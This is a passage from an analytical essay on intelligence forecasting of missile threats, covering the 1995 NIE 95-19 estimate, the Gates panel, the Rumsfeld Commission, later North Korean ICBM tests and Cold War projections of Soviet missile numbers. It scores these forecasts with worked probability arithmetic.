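The estimate's three failures are connected. A senior intelligence official told GAO that analysts create an alternative future by changing a basic assumption, and gave the example "What if countries do not honor the MTCR?" The drafters of NIE 95-19 could not easily have asked this question without first stating their assumption that the MTCR would hold. Asking it would have made an unqualified "will" hard to defend.

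GAO was also unimpressed by the estimate's single paragraph of evidence that nobody would sell an ICBM. The drafters had not shown that the MTCR stopped its members from selling missiles. The most troubling precedent was China's sale to Saudi Arabia of complete missiles with a range of 3,100 km in the late 1980s. The drafters could have argued that China had since promised to follow the MTCR, but they would still have needed to explain why that promise would last until 2010.

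David Osias, who oversaw the day-to-day drafting, disagreed with GAO about the assumptions. He told the Senate committee that the drafters had made some brief assessments with little support, but that these were not disguised assumptions. The distinction does not seem very important, because the forecast that nobody would "otherwise acquire" an ICBM depended on nobody selling one, and readers had little evidence to judge whether that was true.

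Osias also revealed that the analysts had assigned probabilities to each country but left them out of the estimate. For each country, they had looked for the earliest date by which it had a 5 percent chance of deploying an ICBM, given its technology and possible foreign help. Every date fell after 2010, so each country's chance of deploying one by 2010 was below 5 percent. The chance was lower still once the analysts allowed for money and motive. Osias conceded that the exercise was "somewhat subjective".

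These figures could have supported "very unlikely", but not "will not". If each of the six potentially hostile countries had an independent 5 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 1 − 0.95⁶, or about 26 percent. Osias put every country below 5 percent, so 26 percent is an upper limit. At 1 percent each, the combined chance would still be about 6 percent.

In November 1993 the CIA had told Congress that the probability of any other country gaining this capability within 15 years was "low". In written testimony in 1996, McLaughlin called the countries "highly unlikely" to deploy ICBMs in the period. Only the 1995 estimate ruled it out. McLaughlin thought that critics might have reacted differently if the drafters had written "judge" instead of "will", although he did not want to play down how sure the analysts had been.

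He reasonably defended flat statements by noting that readers often accuse estimates of waffling. He also said that analysts seldom claim to be certain, and that he had learned to respect them when they did. The last group that came to him so confident, in 1990, wanted to write that Yugoslavia would fall apart violently within 18 months. He let them, and was glad he did. But one success does not show that analysts are right whenever they feel certain, and the Yugoslav forecast covered only one country over a much shorter period.

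### The Gates panel: a strong case for a narrower claim

Some members of Congress suspected that the White House had influenced the estimate, and Congress ordered an independent review. The CIA director appointed a panel of seven, led by former director Robert Gates. Its unanimous report, released as the CIA's *NIE 95-19* (1996), found no evidence of political interference but called the estimate "politically naive." Senior managers had not warned the analysts how much controversy it would cause. After months of delay, the drafters had rushed to finish it, even though two sets of internal reviewers warned that the analysis was too thin.

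The panel nevertheless thought the technical case against a homemade ICBM was stronger than the drafters had made it look. China had taken more than 20 years to develop one of its ICBMs, and India more than 15 to develop a space rocket, and both had far greater resources than North Korea. A country that obtained the right parts would still have to make them work together, which would take a long time even with foreign engineers. No country had ever developed a multistage long-range missile without flight tests, which had nearly always taken several years.

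These comparisons are useful, but they have a weakness that also affected forecasts of the Soviet bomb. They show how long earlier programmes took, and a later country may be able to buy or copy what those programmes had to invent. The panel's point about fitting the parts together partly answers this objection, since a country that buys an engine must still learn how to build a missile around it.

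The panel mainly criticised the drafters for what they had left out. In its view, they had not thought enough about why a country would want a missile. A government that only wants to terrorise a city can use much less accurate guidance than one that wants to hit a military base. The panel could even imagine a country assembling something that looked like an ICBM and never testing it, just to intimidate the United States.

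It also found that the drafters used two different standards. They dismissed ICBMs because hostile countries lacked the technology, so they gave little attention to motive. They accepted that a country could fire cruise missiles, which fly like small pilotless aircraft, from a ship off the American coast, but dismissed this route because they saw no good reason for anyone to choose it. A route counted as a threat only if a country had both the ability and a motive to use it, and the drafters could reject it after examining only one of these thoroughly.

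The panel thought the drafters had relied too heavily on the MTCR. Russia and China would refuse to sell ICBM technology mainly out of self-interest, and their interests could change. Within 15 years, either might change its policy enough to sell a complete long-range missile. The panel pointed out that hardly anyone in 1986 would have believed the Soviet Union would be gone within about five years.

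The panel recommended a red team of inventive technical people to look for routes to a missile threat before 2010 that the agencies had not considered. Woolsey wanted a more practical version, in which young engineers would see what they could build from parts on the international market. He and Gates both noted that Iraq had surprised the agencies by enriching uranium with an obsolete method that the Americans had abandoned decades earlier. Gates blamed such surprises partly on "western technological arrogance", the belief that there is one best way to do something and that nobody will try another.

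But Gates did not want Congress or the White House to force a red team on the agencies. In 1976 a presidential advisory board commissioned an outside group, the B Team, to reassess Soviet strategic forces. The analysts resented it and suspected that the board had chosen its members for their views. Gates thought the episode had set back the use of outside critics by a decade, so he wanted the agencies to commission their own red teams.

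Gates also told the committee that every major estimate the agencies had got wrong in 30 or 40 years had been "a single outcome forecast". He gave no count, and his claim is weaker evidence against such forecasts than it seems. An estimate that offers several outcomes is harder to call wrong, and a review of failures would miss single-outcome forecasts that succeeded, like the one about Yugoslavia.

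Both sides of the missile defence debate found support in the panel's report. Senator Jon Kyl, who had criticised the estimate, took it to mean that the methodology was "deeply flawed". Cerniello, in *Panel Upholds NIE Assessment of Ballistic Missile Threat to U.S.*, took it as confirming the estimate's conclusion. The panel had endorsed a narrower and more cautious claim than the estimate's, that the United States was "unlikely" to face an "indigenously developed and tested" ICBM from the Third World before 2010, even allowing for foreign parts and advice. It did not endorse the forecast that nobody would "otherwise acquire" one, and it said the United States could not rule out a sale.

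### The Rumsfeld Commission: foreign help as the normal case

The law that required the Gates review also set up a nine-member commission, led by former defence secretary Donald Rumsfeld, to make its own assessment of the missile threat. Republican leaders nominated six members and Democratic leaders three. In July 1998, after six months' work, they reached unanimous conclusions. The Rumsfeld Commission's *Executive Summary* replied to the 1995 drafters that "Foreign assistance is not a wild card. It is a fact."

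An analyst who treats foreign help as a wild card estimates how long a country would take with little of it, then warns that help might shorten the time, while one who treats it as a fact includes it in the main timeline. The commission had good evidence that help was common. Russia had greatly accelerated Iran's missile programme, and Pakistan had recently tested its own version of a North Korean missile, the No Dong. The countries that received help were also starting to trade with one another, so a supplier's promise to stop exporting might come too late.

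The commission concluded that North Korea and Iran could each be able to "inflict major destruction" on the United States within about five years of deciding to acquire the capability, and Iraq within ten. For several of those years, the United States might not know about the decision. It might have "little or no warning" before a missile was ready for use if a country bought a complete missile, launched a shorter-range one from a ship, or stationed or tested its missiles on an ally's territory.

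The commissioners reached these figures by changing the method. Analysts usually started from what they knew a country had done and projected its progress forward. The commission tried to work out what a country still had to do before the first flight of a long-range missile, and then looked at every way it might do it. It paid attention to a programme's inputs, such as the foreign technology a country was seeking and how urgently it was building facilities, because these appear before any test. Richard Garwin, a physicist nominated by the Democrats, wrote in *What we did* (1998) that the commissioners asked what a missile programme would require and then looked for facts that supported or contradicted the idea that a country had one, rather than gathering all the facts first.

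This method corrects a real bias. An analyst who counts only what he can confirm will always be behind when a country hides its work. The commission found that such assessments had lagged important programmes by two to eight years and had missed some completely. The agencies had also expected North Korea to carry out a regular series of tests before deploying the No Dong, but it deployed the missile after what the commission believed was a single successful flight.

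The method also has the opposite bias. An analyst who starts with the hypothesis that a country is secretly building an ICBM can interpret a lack of evidence as good concealment. Considering every possible route also tends to produce short timelines, because somebody can usually think of a quick route. In *Rumsfeld Reprise*, the Arms Control Association objected that these countries still had to master staging, guidance and re-entry, and that most potential suppliers had promised not to help. The association also reports that George Tenet, by then the CIA director, defended his agency's longer timeline in a letter to members of Congress on the day the commission reported.

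The commission and the 1995 forecast disagreed less than they first appear to. The commission judged that the three countries could have an ICBM in five years if they made it a high priority, funded it fully and made good use of foreign help. As Garwin pointed out, it did not predict that any of them would. The 1995 forecast was about what would happen, so both could be true.

The difference also makes the commission's claim harder to test. "Within five years of a decision" sets no deadline unless somebody knows when the decision was made. If no missile appears, a defender of the claim can say that the country never decided to build one. The commission's summary is also inconsistent about what would happen within the five years. One passage refers to a first flight, and others refer to the ability to strike the United States. The 1995 drafters had expected about five years to pass between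 a first flight and deployment, so this ambiguity could account for much of the gap between the two timelines. The commissioners answered that a government content with a few unreliable missiles could deploy them soon after one successful test.

The two groups clearly disagreed about how much warning to expect. Garwin reports that the 1995 drafters expected to see signs of a new ICBM programme 7 to 15 years before deployment, which the commission thought far too optimistic. The commission also rejected their view that launching ballistic missiles from ships was too difficult to be likely. Garwin opposed the missile defence system then under development because he thought a country able to build an ICBM could easily defeat it. His agreement with the rest of the commission is therefore some evidence that its findings did not simply reflect its members' views on missile defence.

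### Five small chances

The reviewers' complaint about neglected routes is easier to judge with numbers. The probabilities in this table are for a single hostile country over the 15 years, and are invented only to show the arithmetic.

| Route | How the 1995 drafters dealt with it | Invented chance |
|---|---|---|
| Build an ICBM alone | Their main subject; they thought it unlikely | 2% |
| Build one with extensive foreign help | Called foreign help a "wild card" | 8% |
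| Buy a complete ICBM | Assumed that nobody would sell one | 3% |
| Buy a space rocket and convert it | Thought it about as hard as building an ICBM | 5% |
| Buy a shorter-range missile and fire it from a ship | Thought it possible but difficult | 5% |

An analyst could fairly call each of these routes unlikely. But the forecast holds only if all five fail. If they are independent, the chance of that is

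0.98 × 0.92 × 0.97 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.79

The forecast therefore has about a 21 percent chance of being wrong. An analyst who considered only the first route would put the chance at 2 percent. He could correctly judge what the country can build alone and still be far too confident that it won't get a missile.

The routes are unlikely to be independent, however. If the five percentages stay the same, the chance that the forecast holds is between 77 and 92 percent, depending on how the routes are related. It is 92 percent if the routes overlap as much as possible, so that extensive foreign help would succeed whenever any other route would. The chance of at least one success is then only 8 percent. If no two routes ever succeed together, perhaps because a government that commits its money to one abandons the rest, the chances add up to 23 percent and the forecast holds 77 percent of the time.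 Assuming independence gives a result close to the lower figure.

More realistically, several routes may depend on the same key assumption. Suppose export controls have an 80 percent chance of holding for the whole period and a 20 percent chance of collapsing. The chance of a country building an ICBM on its own is 2 percent either way. For the four routes that need a foreign supplier, suppose the chances in the table are multiplied by four if the controls collapse and divided by four if they hold. Each route's average chance is then the same as before.

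| Export controls | Chance of this | Chance that all five routes fail |
|---|---|---|
| Hold | 80% | 93% |
| Collapse | 20% | 38% |
| Average | | 82% |

The average is slightly better than the 79 percent for independent routes because the successes tend to occur together. But most of the danger comes from the one case in five in which controls collapse. An analyst who assumes that controls will hold would report 93 percent and omit that case. If he analyzes the collapse as an alternative future, he can tell a planner that the forecast depends on export controls, and that the first big missile sale would be a reason to stop relying on the forecast.

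Dependence can also change the percentages. If a country buys a space rocket and takes it apart, its engineers may learn enough to build an ICBM, so the 2 percent for building one alone would be too low. A country that gets a missile by one route can also sell it to others. The commission worried about this kind of trade between North Korea, Iran and Pakistan, which an analyst who studies each country separately will tend to miss.

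## What happened after the 1995 missile estimate

The 1995 missile estimate covered the 15 years to November 2010. As far as the public record shows, no country outside the declared nuclear powers had a missile by then that could reach the contiguous United States or Canada, so the forecast held. North Korea first flew an ICBM in July 2017, more than six years after the forecast period ended.

The forecast is regarded as a failure largely because North Korea fired a three-stage rocket, the Taepo Dong-1, over Japan on 31 August 1998. Spencer (1999), in *Assessing the Intelligence Community's Report on the Missile Threat*, pointed out that this came less than three years after the agencies had thought North Korea unlikely to obtain the technology for a longer-range ICBM. The launch embarrassed the agencies. The National Intelligence Council admitted in *Foreign Missile Developments and the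 Ballistic Missile Threat to the United States* (1999), the public summary of the next full estimate, that they had not known about the third stage until it flew. In 1994 they had been roughly right about when North Korea would show a rocket with ICBM range, but they had expected a different rocket.

The Taepo Dong-1 still could not threaten the United States. It carried a small satellite, its third stage failed in flight, and North Korea had not shown that it could bring a warhead back through the atmosphere. The council estimated that if North Korea had converted it into a weapon, the re-entry vehicle's structure would have used up about two-thirds of the payload. The remaining third was probably too little for an early nuclear weapon, but it could have held a chemical or biological one.

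The drafters cannot have meant "could threaten" to cover any rocket that a country might convert. Japan, India and Israel were already launching satellites in 1995, so on that reading the forecast was probably wrong on the day it came out.

The table lists the main launches. The physicist David Wright calculated the ranges for 2017, which Acton (2018) reproduces in *Assessing North Korea's Progress in Developing a Nuclear-armed ICBM*. North Korea fired those missiles very steeply, so they came down near Japan, and Wright worked out how far they would have gone on the most efficient path.

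| Date | Launch | Result |
|---|---|---|
| August 1998 | Taepo Dong-1 | Third stage failed |
| July 2006 | Taepo Dong-2 | Failed |
| April 2009 | Unha-2, a space rocket of the Taepo Dong-2 type | Third stage did not ignite |
| November 2010 | End of the forecast's horizon | |
| December 2012 | Unha-3 space rocket | Put a satellite into orbit |
| 4 July 2017 | Hwasong-14 ICBM | Range 6,700 km: Alaska and western Hawaii |
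| 28 July 2017 | Hwasong-14 ICBM | Range 10,400 km: all but the south-east of the contiguous states |
| 28 November 2017 | Hwasong-15 ICBM | Range 13,000 km: all of the United States |

A missile that can reach all of Alaska can also reach the neighbouring part of Canada, so the 4 July test was probably the first to meet the wording of the 1995 estimate.

The Unha-2 rocket came closest to contradicting the estimate within the period it covered. Wright (2011), in *Secretary Gates and the North Korean Missile Threat*, calculated that the rocket could have reached about half of the contiguous states if it had been able to carry a 1,000 kg warhead. But North Korea had designed it to carry a light satellite, and its structure was probably too weak for such a load. Wright also doubted that North Korea had a nuclear weapon that light, and the country still needed a much better heat shield than the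 one on its shorter-range missiles.

In April 2010 James Miller, a senior Pentagon official, told the Senate that neither North Korea nor Iran had an ICBM that could reach the United States, as Garamone (2010) reported in *Official details results of missile review*. In January 2011 Robert Gates, who had led the 1996 review of the estimate and was now defence secretary, said that North Korea would develop an ICBM within five years, according to the U.S. Army's *Gates* (2011).

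The drafters also judged that three friendly countries, India, Israel and Japan, could build an ICBM but were unlikely to. There is no public evidence that any of them had a missile able to reach North America by 2010, although Israel is the least certain case because it does not disclose the range of its missiles.

### Reasons the drafters had not given

The drafters gave the event a probability of zero and it did not happen, so their Brier score is perfect. But an analyst who had given it 5 percent would have scored almost as well. One correct forecast is therefore almost no evidence that the total certainty GAO had criticised was justified.

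The forecast held partly for political reasons. North Korea stopped flight-testing long-range missiles from 1998 to 2006 and regarded the pause as its side of a bargain for continued talks with Washington. Wright attributes a significant part of the country's slow progress to this pause. The drafters had not foreseen it, and they wrote in the estimate's scope note that they did not try to account for alternative economic and political futures.

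The pause lasted nearly eight years, and the first ICBM test came six years and eight months after the forecast period ended. If each year of the pause delayed the ICBM by a full year, the forecast would have failed without the pause. That assumes the largest possible delay. Engineers can do a lot of work between flights, and the launches of 2006 and 2009 failed anyway.

The reviewers were also right about foreign help. The second stage of the Unha-2 looked identical to the SS-N-6, a Soviet submarine missile, and the third stage closely resembled the top of an Iranian space rocket. But this help was not enough to produce an ICBM by 2010. Wright suggests that relying on foreign parts may even have slowed North Korea down, because a country that cannot make a component has to work with the ones it already has.

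The 1995 drafters, if anything, expected the missile North Korea was actually building too early. Some thought the Taepo Dong-2 could fly as early as 1996, and their earliest dates for having it ready for use ran from 2000 to 2005. It first flew in 2006 and failed. So the drafters had good technical grounds for leaning towards "no", but they were too certain, and they were lucky that North Korea stopped testing. The Gates panel's more cautious claim, that a home-built and flight-tested ICBM was unlikely before 2010, also held up and had better support.

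### The critics' own forecasts

In July 1998 the Rumsfeld Commission estimated that North Korea and Iran could build an ICBM within about five years of deciding to do so, and Iraq within ten. Greg Thielmann, who had run an office in the State Department's intelligence bureau, reviewed the forecast five years later in an article for the Arms Control Association. None of the new missile states had flown a missile with even half the range of an ICBM, and none of the commission's scenarios for other kinds of ballistic missile threat to the United States had come about. Thielmann concluded that the commissioners had been wrong about what these countries intended, how fast they could develop missiles, or both.

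Garwin had already defended the commission in 1998 by saying that it had described what these countries had the capacity to do and had not predicted that an ICBM would appear. He is right about the wording of the main conclusion, but the same summary also states that North Korea and Iran were "even now pursuing" missiles to threaten American territory. A reader could fairly assume that the five years had begun. In that case they ended in July 2003, 14 years before North Korea's first ICBM flew. A defender of the commission could instead count from when Kim Jong Un took power at the end of 2011, five and a half years before that flight, which fits the commission's figure well. The timeline is a weak forecast because it can be either 14 years out or nearly exact, depending on when a decision that nobody observed was made. It may still have been good advice about how little warning to expect.

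The National Intelligence Council's 1999 estimate is easier to check because it projected which countries' ICBMs would threaten the United States by a specific year, 2015.

| Country | Rumsfeld Commission, 1998 | 1999 estimate | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| North Korea | About 5 years from a decision | "Most likely" by 2015 | First ICBM test in July 2017 |
| Iran | About 5 years from a decision | "Probably" by 2015 | Satellite launch in 2009, but no ICBM test by 2015 |
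| Iraq | 10 years, once UN controls ended | "Possibly" by 2015 | The US invasion of 2003 removed the government |

The 1999 estimate also dated a threat from a missile's first flight test, whereas earlier estimates had used its deployment. The council reasoned that a country might threaten the United States with a missile it had tested only once. Thielmann objected that this made threats seem to arrive sooner, and that the council had not made clear whether the test had to succeed. The change affects the score for North Korea. Its first test of an actual ICBM came a year and a half after the end of 2015, but the council was also willing to treat a space rocket as an early sign of the threat, so the satellite launch of December 2012 could count.

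The council's "probably" for Iran was a false alarm. Its analysts' views had ranged from a likely test before 2010 to a less than even chance of one by 2015, and the most doubtful group was the most accurate. The Iraqi forecast is hard to score because the council had assumed no major political change. The council also expected the Taepo Dong-2 to fly in 1999 "unless delayed for political reasons". North Korea declared a testing moratorium that September, the month the report came out.

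Perhaps the best forecast of the period came from Thielmann's old bureau at the State Department. In February 2001 Thomas Fingar, one of its senior officials, told the Senate that of the states seeking long-range missiles, only North Korea could threaten American territory with them that decade, and only if it gave up its moratorium. Because the forecast stated its key assumption, planners knew what to watch for.

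Later American forecasts about North Korea mostly continued to predict missiles too early. Gates's five years ran out in January 2016, eighteen months before the first ICBM test. By 2015 officials disagreed about whether the threat had already arrived. Snyder's *U.S. Assessments of North Korean Missile Capabilities Since 2011* lists their statements. In April 2015 the admiral in charge of defending North America said that North Korea could put a nuclear weapon on a KN-08 missile and "shoot it at the homeland". North Korea had paraded the KN-08 but, as far as outsiders knew, had never flown it. The next month a White House spokesman denied that North Korea could make a warhead small enough for a missile.

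### The 2017 forecast: too slow for the missile, perhaps not for the weapon

At the start of 2017, the agencies formally assessed that North Korea would not pose a credible ICBM threat until 2020 at the earliest, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *North Korea advances rapidly in its ability to strike U.S., experts warn* (2017). An official who had taken part in the Trump administration's first policy reviews told New York Times reporters David Sanger and William Broad that he recalled estimates that North Korea would be able to strike the continental United States in 2020, perhaps even 2022. WRAL carried their article as *U.S. Intelligence Failed to Foresee North Korea's Nuclear Strides*.

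North Korea flew its first ICBM that July. By the end of the month, the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), the Pentagon's intelligence service, expected the country to have a reliable nuclear-armed ICBM in 2018, two years earlier than it had previously estimated, according to CBS News' *Worrying update to U.S. assessment of North Korea nuclear threat*.

The 2017 tests demonstrated range, but not that North Korea could deliver a working warhead. A missile flies further with a lighter load, and nobody outside North Korea knows how much these carried. Acton, Wright and a colleague used Japanese television footage to measure the descent of the re-entry vehicle from the 28 July test. It slowed down too early and too high in the atmosphere for a loaded one, which suggests that North Korea had left out the mock warhead. If so, the missile's range with a real warhead would be shorter than 10,400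 km. Acton had little doubt, however, that the larger Hwasong-15 could carry a real warhead to much of the contiguous United States.

There was also no proof that a warhead would survive re-entry. A re-entry vehicle generally heats up faster on a steep path but absorbs more heat in total on a long, flat path towards America, so surviving one does not guarantee surviving the other. North Korea tested a nuclear device that September with a yield probably above 100 kilotons. Acton thought the country had probably made a simpler fission warhead small enough for a missile, but he was less sure about a hydrogen bomb.

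The forecast date of 2020 was about two and a half years too late for a missile with the range to reach the contiguous United States, but it may have been right for a proven nuclear-armed missile. Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory, estimated around the end of 2017 that North Korea needed at least two more years and several more tests to perfect a weapon that could threaten American cities. Mike Pompeo, the CIA director, spoke in January 2018 of "a handful of months".

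The agencies denied that they had been surprised. A spokesman for the Director of National Intelligence said that North Korea's capabilities were "within the projection windows" of recent assessments. If those windows were wide, the agencies may have been better calibrated than the leaked dates suggest, but nobody can check this without seeing the assessments.

Officials have had trouble judging the outcome even years later. In October 2024 DIA listed North Korea as having no deployed ICBMs, and in May 2025 it estimated "10 or fewer". 38 North's *Does North Korea Really Have So Few ICBMs?* describes the low figure as surprising, because North Korea had been testing ICBMs for eight years and had suggested that three types were in service.

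### What the analysts had assumed

Senior intelligence officials told the Times reporters that they had made two wrong assumptions. They had expected North Korea to take about as long to solve the problems of rocketry as other countries had during the Cold War, underrating both modern computer modelling and the foreign expertise North Korea could draw on. They had also misjudged Kim, who made the weapons programme a much higher priority than his father or grandfather had.

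The Rumsfeld commissioners warned in 1998 that the history of American and Soviet missile development "has become irrelevant". For the next twelve years, an analyst who ignored that history would probably have expected a North Korean ICBM too soon, but by 2017 ignoring it was the right approach. Old timelines are sometimes a good guide. For example, the Soviet Union took almost exactly as long as the United States to get from a reactor to a bomb test. Old timelines are more likely to mislead when a latecomer can simulate what earlier engineers had to build and test, or can get their designs.

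The analysts also seem to have focused on the wrong engine. In 2016 North Korea tested its intermediate-range Musudan missile eight times, and seven of the tests failed. Some American officials partly credited a US sabotage programme for the failures. That October Kim halted the tests and switched to a new generation of engines, which his engineers had apparently developed in parallel. The failures were evidence of trouble with the Musudan, but analysts could learn little from them about an engine from another programme.

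Better intelligence might have helped, but North Korea rarely lets its scientists travel, and the United States had often moved satellite coverage to the wars in the Middle East. One official pointed out that missile designs can fit on a thumb drive.

### Where the new engine came from

In August 2017 Michael Elleman, a missile specialist at the International Institute for Strategic Studies, argued that North Korea had developed its missiles so fast because it had acquired a powerful engine from abroad. He compared photographs of the engine with known designs and ruled out every source except the former Soviet Union. The Daily Signal's *Ukraine Says Its Rocket Engines Not Behind North Korea's Missile Success* reports that he concluded it was the RD-250, a Soviet ICBM engine from the 1960s. The engine was less than two metres tall, so smugglers could have moved it by train through Russia.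 Elleman suspected that criminals had exploited poorly paid workers at Ukrainian missile plants, but he did not accuse Ukraine's government, according to Space War's *NKorean missiles based on motor from ex Soviet plant*.

The main technical objection is that the RD-250 has two combustion chambers and the North Korean engine has one. RussianSpaceWeb's *The RD-250 engine at the center of an international storm* calls the resemblance superficial and questions whether North Korea could have reproduced and drastically redesigned such a complicated engine. Yuzhmash, the Ukrainian factory that Elleman's critics were defending, denied any involvement. Its partner, the design bureau Yuzhnoye, agreed that North Korea had received outside help but insisted in a statement on SpaceRef that it had come from someone else. DW reported that Elleman also considered Russia a possible source.

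An expert cited in RUSI's *Ukraine denies selling North Korea nuclear missile engines* (2017) thought people were underestimating the North Koreans. Soviet engineers had built such missile engines in the 1950s after Germans showed them how, so he saw no reason why North Koreans with a Soviet education could not do the same sixty years later.

These experts disagree less about the engine's design than about who built it. Photographs can show that an engine resembles a Soviet one, but not where it was made. American intelligence officials also thought that the new missiles drew on old Soviet designs, and that a handful of freelancers from the former Soviet Union were almost certainly working with North Korea, apparently without the Russian government's support. It therefore seems likely that the engine derives from a Soviet design, but the evidence for a sale from Ukraine is much weaker.

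If North Korea bought finished engines, the forecasters had missed a way it could acquire them, and tighter controls might have cut off the supply. If its engineers adapted a Soviet design and built the engines at home, the forecasters had also underestimated what the country could do on its own. Export controls would then come too late, especially since Kim was already pushing to make missile parts and fuel domestically.

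### Was it an intelligence failure?

Sanger and Broad ranked the episode among the most significant American intelligence failures. William Denn and Kevin Ryan, two career military intelligence officers, rejected that label in an article for West Point's Modern War Institute. They reserved it for negligent analysis with grave consequences, as before Pearl Harbor or in the mistaken judgment that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. They argued that North Korea did not qualify because the agencies had limited resources and had correctly judged that Kim wanted a nuclear missile and was building one, and because their error about the date had not caused deaths or lost a war.

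The consequence test is prone to outcome bias, since the same assessment would have counted as a failure if war had broken out in 2018. Negligence is a better test, but Denn and Ryan apply it too leniently. They treat timing as a matter of degree, whereas a forecast that something will not happen before 2020 is entirely about timing. Some former Obama administration officials conceded that the 2020 date had reduced the pressure to strengthen missile defences, enforce sanctions and consider more covert action.

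Denn and Ryan are more persuasive about what governments should do with such forecasts. They recommend a policy that does not depend on knowing the date, such as deterring North Korea as the United States deterred the Soviet Union. An error of two or three years would then do less harm, although a government deciding when to build missile interceptors would still need a date.

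## Misjudging a rival's pace: Soviet missiles and Chinese weapons

By 2017 American analysts had expected a North Korean ICBM for years and were wrong only about its timing. Forecasters can make the same kind of error about scale. A projection of 400 to 700 missiles, for example, rules out more than 700. American analysts made such projections of Soviet forces year after year, so their record can be scored on many forecasts instead of a single famous estimate.

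### The missile gap

The first American forecasts of Soviet ICBMs were fairly accurate. According to Garthoff's *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*, between 1954 and early 1957 the intelligence agencies expected the missiles to be ready for use in 1960 or 1961. The Soviets deployed the first few in 1961. But after the Soviets tested an ICBM in August 1957 and launched Sputnik, the first satellite, in October, the agencies moved their estimate up to 1958 or 1959. That December they forecast 100 Soviet ICBMs by mid-1959 and up to 500 by mid-1961, but the Soviets had only four in 1961.

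This supposed Soviet lead became known as the "missile gap", and John F. Kennedy campaigned on it in 1960. In August of that year the agencies still expected up to 700 Soviet ICBMs by mid-1963. Air Force intelligence forecast up to 1,200 by mid-1965. The Army and Navy gave lower figures, which were closer to the actual number. The Soviet force levelled off at 209 launchers between 1963 and 1965.

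Garthoff blames a lack of information, combined with a habit of assuming the worst. Analysts thought this habit was prudent, because an underestimate could lead to defeat and an overestimate would only waste money. They also disagreed about why the Soviets had largely stopped testing ICBMs for a long period in 1958 and 1959. The Air Force thought the missile worked and was being deployed, while the CIA, Army and Navy suspected technical trouble. Satellite photographs settled the argument in 1961. The Soviets had found their first ICBM too bulky and were waiting for a better one. The CIA had interpreted the pause in testing correctly, but its own forecasts had still been far too high.

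### Too many, then too few

The agencies cut their projections sharply in September 1961. Within two years they were making the opposite mistake.

| Date of estimate | Projected Soviet ICBM launchers | Actual number |
|---|---|---|
| December 1957 | Up to 500 by mid-1961 | 4 |
| August 1960 | Up to 700 by mid-1963 | No more than 209 |
| October 1963 | 400 to 700 by 1969 | 858 |
| October 1964 | 400 to 700 by mid-1970 | 1,371 |
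| October 1965 | 500 to 800 by mid-1970 | 1,371 |
| October 1966 | 800 to 1,200 by mid-1976 | 1,601 |

The CIA's *Soviet Strategic Force Development, 1960-72* concludes that the agencies underestimated Soviet ICBMs in the 1960s by about as much as they had overestimated them in the 1950s. The table supports this, with the top of the 1957 range 496 launchers too high and the top of the 1964 range 671 too low. But the first error was far larger in proportion, because the 1957 figure was 125 times the actual number, while the 1964 figure was about half the actual number.

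Albert Wohlstetter, a strategist at the University of Chicago, had pointed out the underestimates in 1974, in *Is There a Strategic Arms Race?* He was testing the popular belief that American officials always exaggerated Soviet forces and so kept the arms race going. From 1962 the defence secretary's annual reports to Congress had included projections of Soviet ICBMs, submarine-launched missiles and bombers. Wohlstetter compared these projections with what the Soviets had deployed by each projection's target date, up to the early 1970s. In 51 comparisons, deployment exceeded the middle of the projected range 49 times and the top of it 42 times.

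If the middle of each range had been an unbiased guess, deployment should have exceeded it about half the time, and the chance of 49 or more out of 51 independent forecasts missing on the same side would have been less than one in a trillion. But each year's report drew on much the same assumptions as the last, so the audit is better evidence of a few repeated errors than of 49 separate ones. The audit also shows that the ranges were much too narrow, since actual deployment fell outside them at least four times in five.

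Wohlstetter's result also depends on his starting date. If he had begun in 1957, he would have had to include some of the largest overestimates of the Cold War. His audit disproves the belief that American officials always exaggerated, but it doesn't show that they usually underestimated.

### Why the correction overshot

Satellite photographs showed how many missiles the Soviets had and would soon have, because new launch sites take time to build and are visible from above. The October 1963 estimate was accurate for the next two years. For later years, analysts had to judge how many missiles Soviet leaders wanted, which photographs could not show.

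During the missile gap, analysts assumed that the Soviets wanted as many ICBMs as they could build. When satellites found only a handful, the analysts lowered their forecasts by assuming instead that the Soviets wanted just enough to deter an attack, which a few hundred well-protected missiles could do. This new key assumption had no better support than the old one. In 1964 the agencies stated, without dissent, that they did not expect the Soviets to try to match the number of American missiles and bombers. Even the Air Force, which usually gave the highest figures, expected no more than 900 Soviet ICBMs by 1970.

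Garthoff finds this hard to understand. The United States also wanted mainly to deter an attack, and it was deploying more than 1,000 ICBMs. The Soviets could be expected to want a similar margin of safety and the prestige of equal numbers.

The analysts' errors are partly excusable because Soviet policy changed. According to the CIA, Nikita Khrushchev had kept defence spending fairly stable by cutting conventional forces to pay for missiles. His colleagues overthrew him in October 1964, and the new leadership under Leonid Brezhnev expanded both, which nobody writing in 1963 could have been sure would happen. The forecasts of 1966 and 1967 are harder to excuse, because the agencies could see the buildup and still projected that it would soon slow down.

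The agencies overestimated some Soviet weapons while underestimating others, so simply lowering every forecast would not have helped. In the mid-1950s they forecast 700 to 800 Soviet heavy bombers, which could reach the United States, but the Soviets never fielded more than 150, apart from about 50 tankers. They also expected the medium bombers, which threatened Europe and Asia, to level off at about 700, but by 1960 there were more than twice as many. In February 1960 they thought the Soviets wanted 250 launchers for medium- and intermediate-range missiles, but the Soviets built 709.

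American analysts cared most about weapons that could hit America and assumed Soviet planners did too. The Soviets were at least as worried about the American and allied forces stationed near their borders. Halving every projection would have improved the forecasts of ICBMs and heavy bombers but worsened the forecasts of other weapons.

By 1970 the agencies had widened their forecast range to between 1,350 and 2,100 ICBMs. Garthoff considers this too broad to be of much use, but it did reflect how little the agencies knew. It also contained the final figure of 1,601, though a 1972 arms control agreement helped keep the total within the range by stopping the Soviets from building more launchers.

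The low forecasts of the 1960s also contributed to a new round of high ones. Garthoff traces the alarm of the 1970s partly to the discovery that the agencies had underestimated the Soviet build-up. In 1976 an outside group, the B Team, criticised the agencies for complacency. It projected that the Soviet Union would have 500 Backfire bombers by 1984, but the actual number was 235. Robert Gates later deplored the group's effect on the agencies.

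### The J-20 fighter

As defence secretary, Gates predicted in a speech in Chicago on 16 July 2009 that China would have no fifth-generation fighters by 2020 and only a handful by 2025. Fifth-generation fighters are the newest kind and are hard to detect on radar. The American F-22 is one, and Gates wanted to stop buying it at 187 aircraft. He argued that the United States did not need more F-22s because it would have nearly 1,100 fifth-generation fighters of all types by 2020. Five days later, the Senate voted to remove the money for more F-22s.

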